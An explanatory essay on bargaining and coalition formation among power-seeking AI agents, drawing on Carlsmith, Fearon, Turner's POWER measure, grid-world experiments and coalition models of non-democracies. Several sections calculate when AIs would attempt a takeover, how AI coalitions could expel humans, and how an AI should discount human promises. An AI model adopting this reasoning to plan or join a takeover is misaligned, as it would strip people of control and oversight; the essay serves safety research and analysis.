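# Bargaining and coalitions among AI agents that seek power

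## Agents that want only power, and the offers they could be made

Researchers who study bargaining among power-seeking AI agents examine how several AI systems, each seeking its own power, would deal with one another and with humans. Their work draws on AI safety research and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Rival companies build AI systems and run many copies of them at once, whereas much of the classic writing on the danger from advanced AI describes a single system against humanity. If some of these systems wanted more power than humans meant to give them, they might do better by working together than by acting alone, and they might also do better by accepting a deal from humans.

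Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including when others resist. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend, and a takeover happens when one or more AIs gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The theory often uses a power-only agent, whose sole final goal is its own share of power. This agent is an idealisation, like the textbook firm that seeks only profit. Nobody has shown that any existing AI system is like this, and whether AIs would seek power at all is a separate question with its own evidence.

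### What the agent wants power for

The usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power is that power is a means to other ends. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer people able to stop you, so agents with very different goals should all find power useful. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mostly uses this version of the argument in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He also considers it a real possibility that training could produce an AI that values power for its own sake, if power kept proving useful and the habit of seeking it became a goal. But he thinks this possibility needs a separate argument about how AIs acquire their motives.

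Humans could satisfy an AI that wants power in order to prove theorems by giving it computers to prove them on, with little say over anything else. An agent that wants only power would have to be offered power itself. But Carlsmith counts freedom, resources, survival, social influence and protection from modification as forms of power, and humans could grant some of these without handing over the government.

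It also matters whether the agent wants a share of power or supremacy. If all the power in the world is 100 units, an agent that wants a share is better off with 30 units than with 20, and some number of units will be enough for it to accept a deal. An agent that wants supremacy cares only about being on top, so it gains nothing from 30 units if another agent has more, and it will not accept a deal that leaves it second. Two such agents also make poor allies, because at most one of them can get what it wants.

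### The choice to attempt a takeover

Carlsmith reduces an AI's decision to a comparison between its best rogue option, meaning the best way of grabbing power that its makers did not intend, and its best non-rogue option. If the rogue plan succeeds, the outcome is the power the AI ends up with and the circumstances in which it must use it. The AI's choice depends on how satisfied it is with the non-rogue option, how strongly it wants the outcome of a successful rogue plan, how inhibited it is about the steps needed to get there, and how averse it is to a failed attempt.

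His example is an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system and gives herself an even chance of success. She would have to lie and steal. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to live on the run under a false identity. If she fails, she may have to face the police. Whether she goes ahead depends on the money, how much she likes her job and how much she minds lying.

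The scheme is simpler for an agent that wants only power. It has no scruples, so inhibition matters only where a step along the path would reduce its power. If the agent also maximizes expected value, which Carlsmith does not require, the offer needed to stop it can be calculated. An AI with a 50% chance of ending up with 40 units of power, and nothing if it fails, expects 20 units from the attempt, so a non-rogue option worth 21 units should be enough to stop it.

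Raising the value of that option is a form of what Carlsmith calls option control, which is shaping what an AI can do and get. He contrasts it with motivation control, which is shaping what the AI wants. If an agent wants only power, motivation control has by assumption failed, which leaves only option control.

How good the alternative has to be depends heavily on how easy the takeover is. Carlsmith complains that much of the classic literature assumed, without saying so, that takeover would be very easy because a superintelligent AI would have a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Such an AI need not worry about failure, which is very unlikely. It need not worry much about its inhibitions either, because it has so many routes to takeover that it can probably find one that violates none of them. Even a slight preference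 for having taken over is then enough to motivate it, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that must make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has.

An AI faces a real trade-off when success isn't easy. With the same gain of 40 units, a 95% chance of success makes the attempt worth 38 units and a 10% chance makes it worth 4. At 95%, humans could hardly make an attractive offer without surrendering most of what the AI hopes to seize, while at 10% quite modest concessions might be enough. So offering AIs concessions not to revolt makes sense mainly in the period, if there is one, when a revolt would be a gamble.

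### One dominant AI, or many

Carlsmith treats a single AI with a decisive advantage as the extreme case of a wider condition he calls global vulnerability, in which humanity's hold on power depends on AIs not choosing to seize it, or on humans actively restricting what the AIs can do. He is fairly hopeful about avoiding a single dominant AI, but that hope depends on other powerful AIs keeping it in check, and they might join it instead. *The Polarity Problem*, by contrast, starts from the suggestion that worlds with many power-seeking AIs tend to be safer than worlds with one. Both views can be right if having many AIs makes a takeover harder but not impossible.

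The AIs need not plan together to take over. An earlier post, *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguishes takeovers that AIs coordinate from ones in which several AIs grab power independently, close enough in time that humans cannot recover. It also describes a case between the two, where one AI starts a revolt and others join in, hoping to share the gains.

It is harder to explain why several AIs would seek power together than why one would try alone. The AIs must all be misaligned, they must be able to coordinate, and coordinating must be in their interest, even though a deal among AIs with different values usually reduces what each one gets. Carlsmith also asks, as few people do, why the AIs would team up with each other rather than with some group of humans who would keep a real share of power at the end.

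AIs that share goals might cooperate as a faction, which counts as one player in a bargain. Copies of one model are the obvious candidates, but copies can also be selfish. Carlsmith compares selfish copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist. Copies of a power-only agent fit that description because each wants power for itself. They would be rivals, and if they cooperated at all, it would be because they had made a deal.

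A small example shows what such a deal might look like. A coalition is a set of agents that act together and divide what they gain. Suppose humans hold 40 of the 100 units of power and three AIs hold 25, 20 and 15. Suppose also that any coalition with more than half the total can impose its will on everyone else, which makes it a winning coalition. The three AIs can win together, with 60 units, but no two of them can win alone. Humans can win with any one of the AIs, even the weakest. If the AIs agree to divide the world in proportion to their strength, the weakest gets 15/60 of it, or 25 units. (Whether the other two would later expel it is the problem of self-enforcing coalitions.) The weakest AI is a natural one for humans to approach, because the revolt cannot win without it.

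### What it would take to buy one member

The weakest AI's outside option is what it expects to get if it refuses the deal on offer and joins the revolt instead. The revolt has the bigger side but could still fail. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding, and the AI gets 25 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the outside option is worth 0.6 × 25 = 15 units.

Its reservation price is the smallest offer it would accept instead. If it values every unit of power equally and fully trusts the humans, its reservation price is also 15 units.

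The AI may not trust humans to keep their promise, though. Credibility is the probability an agent assigns to a promise being kept. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep theirs, a promise of 15 units is worth 7.5 to it, and humans have to promise 30 for the offer to be worth 15.

The reservation price changes again if power has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit is worth less to the agent than the one before. Suppose the value of power to the AI is the square root of the number of units it holds. The 25 units it hopes for are then worth 5, and a 60% chance of them is worth 3. A guaranteed 9 units are also worth 3. The reservation price therefore falls from 15 units to 9, because a gamble appeals less to an agent that would get most of the benefit from the first few units.

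The effect reverses if the AIs doubt the promise. If they see a 50% chance that humans will keep it, the AI with diminishing returns needs a promise it values at 6, which takes 36 units, while the AI without them needs 30 units. The human offer is now also a gamble, and diminishing returns make an AI averse to gambles. Diminishing returns therefore help humans only to the extent that AIs believe human promises.

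### Why a deal should exist

Political science has a general argument that parties in conflict should be able to find a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states do not avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome it would have produced.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. Side A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, so it prefers any division that gives it more than 0.5. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it prefers any division that gives it more than 0.3 and A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>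 are the two sides' costs, so its width is the total cost of the fight.

The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions: both sides know that a true probability of victory exists, they can divide the stakes, and neither likes to gamble on all or nothing. Fearon was writing about states, but the arithmetic is the same if A is a coalition of AIs and B is humanity.

A bargaining range means that some deal beats fighting for both sides, but that deal may still be bad for humans. If the AIs' chance of winning is 0.95, the range starts at 0.85, and every deal they would accept leaves humans with less than 0.15. If the damage to humans from a war were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range in the original example would extend up to 0.9, because humans would accept much worse terms to avoid fighting.

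### Why rational parties fight anyway

Fearon finds three ways in which rational parties could still end up at war, and he takes only two of them very seriously.

One reason bargaining can fail is private information. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. If A insists on a share of at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.5, they can't find a split both would accept. Talking may not fix this, because each side has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not talk Russia out of its confidence, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. AIs and humans would have the same problem when bargaining with each other. An AI that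 wants a better offer has reason to exaggerate what it could do in a revolt, and one that is still preparing a revolt has reason to play it down.

Another proposed cause of war is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can usually add side-payments or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, denies that indivisibility is a separate cause at all. If A would win the throne with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value, a war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it. But once the lots are drawn, the loser would still do better by fighting than by accepting the result.

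Agents that want supremacy have no use for a share of power, but in principle a lottery that gave them a fair chance at total power would be of use to them. It is hard to see who would enforce the result, and humans might well refuse a lottery in which losing means permanent subjection.

That leaves promises that the other side cannot trust, which Fearon calls commitment problems. He describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise, and repeated dealings do not help because the victim would not survive to the next round. A large enough advantage to striking first also eliminates the bargaining range. If attacking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, and being attacked first lowers it to 0.45, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least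 0.65, and B only if A gets at most 0.55.

Shifts in power cause the same difficulty. A side that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but its rival knows that it will be able to demand more once it is strong. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes and both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight at once when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

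The balance of power between humans and AIs could shift either way. If AIs are gaining power, humans have reason to doubt AI promises to leave them a share. If humans are getting better at controlling AIs, an AI has reason to doubt that they will still keep their promises in a few years. A binding commitment, which is a promise that its maker cannot later break or would lose by breaking, would solve either problem, but it is far from obvious how either side could make one.

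The AIs in a coalition have this problem with each other too. The weakest AI, the one without diminishing returns, might see only an 80% chance that its partners would give it the promised 25 units after a victory. Its place in the revolt would then be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 25 = 12 units. If it saw a 50% chance that humans would keep their word, they could win it over by promising slightly more than 24 units, down from 30. All three numbers in that calculation could change a great deal with the coalition's size, its structure and its members' ability to make binding commitments, so whether a human offer beats a place in the coalition may depend on these too.

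## Grid-world experiments on power between agents with different goals

If power is useful for almost any goal, AIs with unrelated goals may compete for it even when the goals themselves don't conflict. Members of a coalition would then have reason to work against one another from the start. A few researchers have tested this idea on simulated agents that move around small grids. These agents are much simpler than language models and, unlike power-only agents, each has some other goal that power might help it reach.

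### Putting a number on power

The experiments use a measure from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in an environment made of states, such as the cells of a grid, and each state gives it some reward. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, stands for the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues ask how well the agent could do from a given state if it acted perfectly, and then average the answer over many possible goals. They write the result in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense:

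POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)]

V<sub>R</sub>(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent with reward function R collects from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets that without doing anything. E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step.

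Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward forever, and over many goals that reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state, it will pick the state with the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3, and a third choice of the same kind would raise it to 3/4. If the agent had only the second state to visit and had to return after each visit, its POWER would be only about 0.61 with γ at 0.5.

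Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible futures. An optimal player would therefore avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's actual score. "Most" here means that whenever an assignment of rewards makes the branch with fewer options best, swapping rewards between states produces another assignment that makes the branch with more options best.

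The proofs cover only perfect agents, and they say nothing definite about whether an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from others.

### Two players who could both win

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to several players. Each player draws a goal at random and chooses an action, and its reward depends on what everyone does. Its POWER is the average reward it could get by choosing the best action for each goal it might have, while the other players' strategies stay fixed:

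POWER<sub>i</sub> = E[max<sub>a</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(t, a)]

Here t is player i's goal, a is one of its actions, and f<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected reward given how the others play. The average is over the goals the player might have.

Their theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so one player's gain is another's loss. In such a game the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

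The smallest example is a game of chess between two beginners. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black, so the rewards always add up to 0. Both beginners play so badly that a perfect player would beat either of them. If White's strategy stays fixed, Black could win by playing perfectly, so Black has a POWER of 1. The same is true for White, so the total is 2. If both players were perfect, one could force a win and would have a POWER of 1, while the other would have −1, for a total of 0. The beginners' total is higher because each could exploit the other's mistakes.

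The general proof uses the same idea. Each player gets at most the best it could have got, and the amounts the players actually get add up to c.

Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as players get better. In the comments on the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that on this definition total power is greatest when everyone plays badly. He suggested a measure of "useful power" that would give each player its share of the total. Turner replied that the common intuition was wrong. For bargaining, Kokotajlo's version is closer to what is needed. The 100 units in the earlier example of three AIs and humans were shares of this kind, so they would still add up to 100 however badly anyone played.

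The theorem also doesn't show whether unrelated goals lead to conflict, because a constant-sum game assumes total conflict from the start. Stavrianos said in the comments that the general claim was a conjecture. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, looked for a scale running from total conflict to identical goals, but it did not connect that scale to the scarcity of POWER. It did note a link to bargaining, in which players can treat what each could guarantee itself without cooperation as a fallback and bargain over the surplus.

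### A slow human and a fast AI

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence* and the posts leading up to it, study the question experimentally. They put two agents on a grid, representing a human and a powerful AI. The human agent learns first, working out its best behaviour for each of many reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's behaviour and let the AI work out its best response for each pair of goals the two agents might have. The idea is that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that, to the AI, people would seem to be standing still.

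The last step is to compute both agents' POWER at every state. The AI's POWER is still what a perfect agent could get. The human's behaviour is no longer optimal because it learned in a world without a competent AI, so the human's POWER is what it gets without having adapted to the new world.

The first grid had three rows of three cells. Each agent could stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, and both could stand on the same cell. A state was the pair of agents' positions, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 states.

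Harris and Suo varied how similar the agents' goals were by changing the correlation between their rewards. At 1 the rewards were identical, and at 0 they were unrelated. At 0.3, for example, the agents had identical rewards 30% of the time and unrelated ones otherwise. Harris and Suo then measured the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's POWER across all states. When this correlation is positive, states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and when it is negative, they tend to be bad for the other.

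When the two agents had identical goals, their POWER correlation was 1, as it must be when both always receive the same reward. The human was slightly better off with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). The AI shared the human's goals and was better at achieving them, so the AI's freedom of movement helped the human more than the human's own did.

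When the agents' goals were unrelated, the POWER correlation fell to about −0.5. Both agents did best in the centre, where they had the most options. The human also did better when the AI was stuck in a corner, but the human's position made little difference to how well the AI did. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, meaning that agents with unrelated goals still tend to disagree about which states are good. The POWER correlation returned to zero only when the reward correlation reached about 0.2. They warn that this curve depends strongly on how they mixed identical and unrelated rewards, so the 0.2 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how similar an AI's goals would have to be to ours.

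### Why the human minds where the AI stands

The agents compete for the centre even though they can both stand in it. This seems to be because Harris and Suo assign rewards to pairs of positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely new set of rewards.

A small calculation shows how this can hurt the human. Suppose the human looks only one step ahead and has two cells to choose from. If the AI cannot move, the human knows each cell's reward and takes the better one, which gives it 0.67 on average. If the AI also has two cells to choose from, the human expects it to pick at random, so the human can do no better than choose the cell with the higher average reward across the AI's two possible positions. These averages differ less than single rewards do, so the human gains less from choosing and gets only 0.62. The AI's own average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so the extra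 option helps the AI at the human's expense, even though the AI is not trying to harm the human.

But if the human could predict how the AI would respond to each of its moves, the human would get 0.67 again despite the AI's extra option. The conflict in this tiny case comes entirely from the human's failure to anticipate the AI, and some of the conflict on the real grids probably does too. Two AIs that could predict each other well might therefore be less at odds than the −0.5 suggests, but Harris and Suo never tested two agents that learn equally fast.

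### A maze, and a rule against sharing cells

The two researchers then used a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 states, and kept the agents' goals unrelated throughout. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They also added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents to stand on the same cell, so one could block the other. The POWER correlations were as follows.

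| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The conflict also appeared in a larger, more complicated world. When the agents could share cells, the short-sighted human did worse with the AI at a junction (0.653) than with the AI in a corridor (0.680), again because the AI had more options at the junction.

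The rule against sharing cells had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are adjacent, which hurts both. This gave them a common interest in keeping apart and made the correlation less negative. Far-sighted agents also get in each other's way, but the AI could exploit this. Its POWER was highest when the human was inside a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. The human's POWER was very low in the same states. Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared fairly suddenly as they raised γ past about 0.9.

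Far-sighted agents are the better model of an AI that plans a takeover, so the trap is the more worrying of the two results. But the result comes from one corridor in one maze. Harris and Suo say they have shown that these effects can exist but have not systematically studied how common they are. They ran hundreds of experiments and describe only a handful. They also drew all rewards evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often rare and very unequal. Correlation is also a crude measure of how well two agents' goals fit together, because the agents could agree about nearly every state even if the AI's favourite was the human's worst, and a capable AI would go straight to its favourite.

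Besides aligning the agents' goals, another possible remedy is power regularization, a training method from 2023 that makes agents balance their reward for a task against the concentration of power. In experiments, agents trained this way sought less power than agents trained on the task alone, and they avoided catastrophes when one of them departed from its usual behaviour.

### Whether agents pursue what is useful to them

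All of this work measures how useful power would be to an agent, and philosophers have questioned how well that predicts what an agent will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility over a series of choices and chance events. He assumes we know nothing about their goals, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they want. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful to most such agents, but proves that we cannot always rank their options by power without knowing something about their goals.

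An AI that could control either a country's factories or its newspapers would get more power from the factories if it wanted to make things, and from the newspapers if it wanted to change people's minds. Turner and colleagues' formula assigns a POWER value to every state, but someone must first decide how likely each goal is, and a different decision can reverse the states' ranking. For example, the dead end would have the highest POWER if every agent's goal were to stay there.

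This is also a problem for calculating offers, because counting power in units assumes that an AI can compare any two packages of power. If humans offered an AI legal rights and computing time instead of a share in a takeover, its answer could be hard to predict without knowing what it wanted them for.

Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled both the factories and the newspapers would not need to choose between them. A lone AI on the verge of a takeover may have a good chance of such power, but a coalition member is a weaker fit because the coalition might win nearly everything while each member gets only a part.

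Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He accepts that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would be useful to AIs with many different goals therefore does not show that they would pursue it. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on the even stronger claim that they would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently.

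Advocates usually try to close this gap by arguing that AIs may be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be slight, as in an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. The argument needs AIs that care far too little about whether they disempower humans, or that care about something else so much that it outweighs everything else. He doubts that known training failures are evidence for misalignment of this kind, since many of them involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests. He also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

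The chat is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does during a task. The bank robbery is a better argument. It hardly applies to the agents in the maze, each of which has a single goal and no scruples, or to a power-only agent. But it does mean that applying the maze results to real AIs requires some further reason to think real AIs would be similarly single-minded. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not provide one.

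Turner has since disowned part of the approach. In a note above his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, he warns that the post treats reward functions as if they specified goals, which he now considers a damaging misconception. He thinks reward in training often works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system, and that a system trained with reward need not end up wanting reward. This does not affect the mathematics, and the agents on the grids do maximize reward, because the experimenters computed the best behaviour directly. But a trained neural network may not maximize reward, so the grids are a poorer guide to such networks than they first seemed.

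### No way to make a deal

Even if real AIs resembled these agents, the experiments would leave out most of what matters in a bargain. The agents can't send messages or make promises, and the human can't change its behaviour in response to anything the AI does. There are only two agents, so neither has a third party to ally with or against.

POWER is also a poor measure of bargaining strength, because having fewer options sometimes helps. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has given up an option but will probably win, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. Turner used this example in the discussion of the 2021 post and said that their definition did not try to cover it. The grids don't capture bargaining strength either. An AI that has trapped the human in the corridor would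 be in a strong position to negotiate, but it cannot offer to let the human out in return for something.

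## A model of ruling coalitions in which no promise binds

Dictators and members of military juntas depend on partners whose promises nobody can enforce. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, model how an elite decides who rules and who is expelled. The players in their model are close to power-only agents, though the paper does not discuss AI. Unlike the agents on the grids, these players can make offers and choose allies.

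Each player has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. It wins if it holds more than a fraction α of the power of all the players still in the game, where α is at least one half. The winners permanently expel everyone else and divide a prize in proportion to their power. A player with 3 units of power gets a quarter of the prize in a coalition with 12 units, but only a seventh in a coalition with 21. Players therefore want to be in the winning coalition and want its other members to be weak.

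After a coalition wins, its members can turn on each other. Any subgroup with more than a share α of the coalition's power can expel the rest, and no one can make a binding promise not to. A coalition lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup has both the power and the desire to expel the other members.

### Why pairs break and threes can hold

Under majority rule, where α is one half, if two partners have powers 3 and 4, the stronger has more than half of their combined 7 units. It can therefore expel the weaker, and it does so to keep everything. The same happens to every pair whose members are not exactly equal in power.

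If a third member with 5 units of power joins, no member has a majority of the 12 units, so nobody can take over alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The member with 4 units therefore refuses to join the member with 5 against the member with 3, and the member with 3 refuses to join either of the others. All three stay, with shares of 25%, 33% and 42%.

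Acemoglu and colleagues say their main insight is that a coalition holds together because the smaller coalitions that could replace it would not. In a coalition of three, the weakest member is safe, even if the others don't like it, because the middle one needs it as protection from the strongest. This protection fails if the strongest member is more powerful than the other two combined, as with powers 3, 4 and 8.

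The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which humans hold 40 units of power and three AIs hold 25, 20 and 15. The two stronger AIs could expel the weakest after a victory, but the AI with 20 units would refuse, because the AI with 25 could then expel it. The weakest AI can therefore count on its place in the coalition. If it joined humans instead, they would win with 55 units between them, but humans would hold 40 of those and could expel it afterwards. When the AI saw a 50% chance that humans would keep their word, a large enough promise could win it over. In this model the chance is zero, so a promise of any size is worth nothing to the AI.

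### The rule that picks the rulers

Which coalition ends up ruling a large group depends on which smaller coalitions would last, and that depends on which still smaller ones would last. The paper's rule therefore starts with single players and works up to larger groups. P(X) is the total power of a group X, and R(X) is the coalition that ends up ruling it.

1. A single player rules itself, so R(X) = X when X has one member.
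2. For a larger group, list every smaller coalition Z inside it that wins, so that P(Z) > αP(X), and that would last, so that R(Z) = Z.
3. If the list is empty, the whole group rules. Otherwise the coalition on the list with the least total power rules.

With M(X) for the list, the rule in symbols is:

R(X) = arg min P(A), over all A in M(X) and X itself

"Arg min" means the coalition with the smallest P(A). X has more power than any coalition inside it, so the formula selects X only when no other coalition is available.

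The coalition with the least power prevails because all its members prefer it and together they are strong enough to impose it. Any coalition with more power would give each of them a smaller share, or no share if it left them out.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the rule from four requirements. The ruling coalition must come from within the group, be strong enough to win, and be self-enforcing, and the group must never end up with one such coalition when a less powerful one was available. They prove that exactly one rule meets all four requirements, and that it picks a single coalition as long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power.

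They then show that far-sighted players would reach the same result by bargaining. A randomly chosen player proposes a winning coalition, and its members vote in turn. If those in favour have enough power, they expel everyone outside the proposed coalition, and bargaining starts again among the rest. If not, someone else makes a proposal. Players who foresee all of this reach the ruling coalition in a single step, because the strong know that the weak would reject any offer that would leave them exposed later.

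### When the strongest player loses

The results are less obvious with four players. The paper works through two societies under majority rule, one with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 and one with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10. No player has a majority alone in either society, and pairs never last, so the outcome depends on the three-member coalitions.

| Society | Three-member coalition | Strongest member against the other two | Self-enforcing? |
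|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 against 7 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 10 | 10 against 7 | No |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 5, 10 | 10 against 8 | No |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 4, 5, 10 | 10 against 9 | No |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 4, 7 | 7 against 6 | No |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 4, 10 | 10 against 6 | No |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 7, 10 | 10 against 9 | No |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 10 against 11 | Yes |

In the first society, the player with 10 units is stronger than any two of the others combined, so no two of them would risk sharing power with it. The three others are safe with one another, and their combined 12 units are enough to expel the strongest player, which then loses everything.

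In the second society, the three weaker players have 13 units together and could also expel the strongest. But the player with 7 units would then be stronger than the other two combined and could expel them. The players with 4 and 7 units are safer with the strongest player, because together they can hold it in check, so the three of them expel the player with 2 units.

### Why seven of eight near-equals expel the eighth

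Acemoglu and colleagues also ask how large a ruling coalition will be when its members are almost equally strong. They assume the members' powers are so similar that any coalition outweighs any other with fewer members. Under majority rule, the ruling coalition can then have only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 members, and so on, where each number is twice the previous one plus one.

Three members with nearly equal power hold together, as before. In a group of four, any three are a majority and would last, so three of them expel the fourth. Three of five are also a majority, and in a group of six, some three members slightly outweigh the other three. So groups of four, five and six all shrink to three. A group of seven stays whole, because three members are no longer a majority, and four, five or six would be a majority but would not last.

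With eight players, only a coalition of seven can both win and last. The eight expel their strongest member, because the lightest such coalition is the one that forms. Fourteen nearly equal players would shrink to seven, but fifteen would all stay, because seven are not a majority of fifteen. Among a thousand selfish and almost identical copies of an AI, 511 would rule and expel the other 489, provided the copies were very nearly equal in strength.

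The paper shows that requiring more than a bare majority to win can make the ruling coalition smaller. Suppose α, the share of power a group must exceed to expel the rest, is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Two of three near-equals have about 67% of the power, so they can still expel the third. The stronger of the two then has only slightly more than 50% of their joint power, which would be enough to expel its partner if α were 0.5 but is too little at 0.6. The pair therefore lasts, and the ruling coalition has two members instead of three. A higher α makes it harder to expel outsiders but also harder to betray a partner, and the second effect makes small conspiracies safer. With α at 0.6, the possible coalition sizes for near-equals start with 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12. Each size after the first is the smallest whole number greater than the previous one divided by α.

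### Humans as one of the players

The paper's rule can also be applied to a case the paper does not consider. Suppose humans are the player with power 10 and the other three players are AIs with powers 3, 4 and 5. Humans are twice as strong as the strongest AI and hold 45% of all power, but the AIs still form the ruling coalition and expel the humans.

Humans would want to win over at least one AI, and one is enough, because their 10 units and its 3 make 13 of the 22, a majority. But an AI that accepted their offer would be alone with a partner that could expel it at any time. Even if two AIs accepted together, humans would outweigh the two combined. No AI can safely accept, even if humans mean to keep their promise, because the AIs in the model expect every player to later act in its own interest.

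If humans had only 4.5 units, they would be in the ruling coalition. All four possible three-member coalitions would last, and the one with the least total power would consist of humans and the two weaker AIs, with powers 4.5, 3 and 4. It would expel the strongest AI, and humans would get 39% of the prize. The two AIs would accept humans as partners because together they could defend themselves against a human side this weak. The table shows how the result changes with human power while the AIs stay at 3, 4 and 5.

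| Power of humans | Ruling coalition | Share of humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The three AIs | None |
| 2.5 | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 | 26% |
| 4.5 | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 | 39% |
| 10 | The three AIs | None |
| 13 | Humans alone | All |

Humans belong to the ruling coalition if they have between 1 and 5 units, or more than 12, when they need no allies. Between 5 and 12 they are left out because they are a threat to the AIs but cannot defeat the AIs' combined force.

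It doesn't follow that humans should weaken themselves. The weakening would have to be irreversible, and the AIs would have to be able to verify it. Humans would also be relying on their estimate of the AIs' power, because if they cut their own power to 5.5 units, they would still be expelled and would be less able to fight back.

Humans could also hand over power instead of promising it. If they gave 2.75 of their 10 units to the AI with 5, that AI would have 7.75 and humans 7.25. Humans and the recipient would then each outweigh the other two AIs combined, so those two could not safely form a coalition with only one of them. The ruling coalition would be humans, the recipient and the AI with 3 units. The recipient would get 43% of the prize, slightly more than the 42% it could expect from a revolt, and humans would get 40% instead of nothing.

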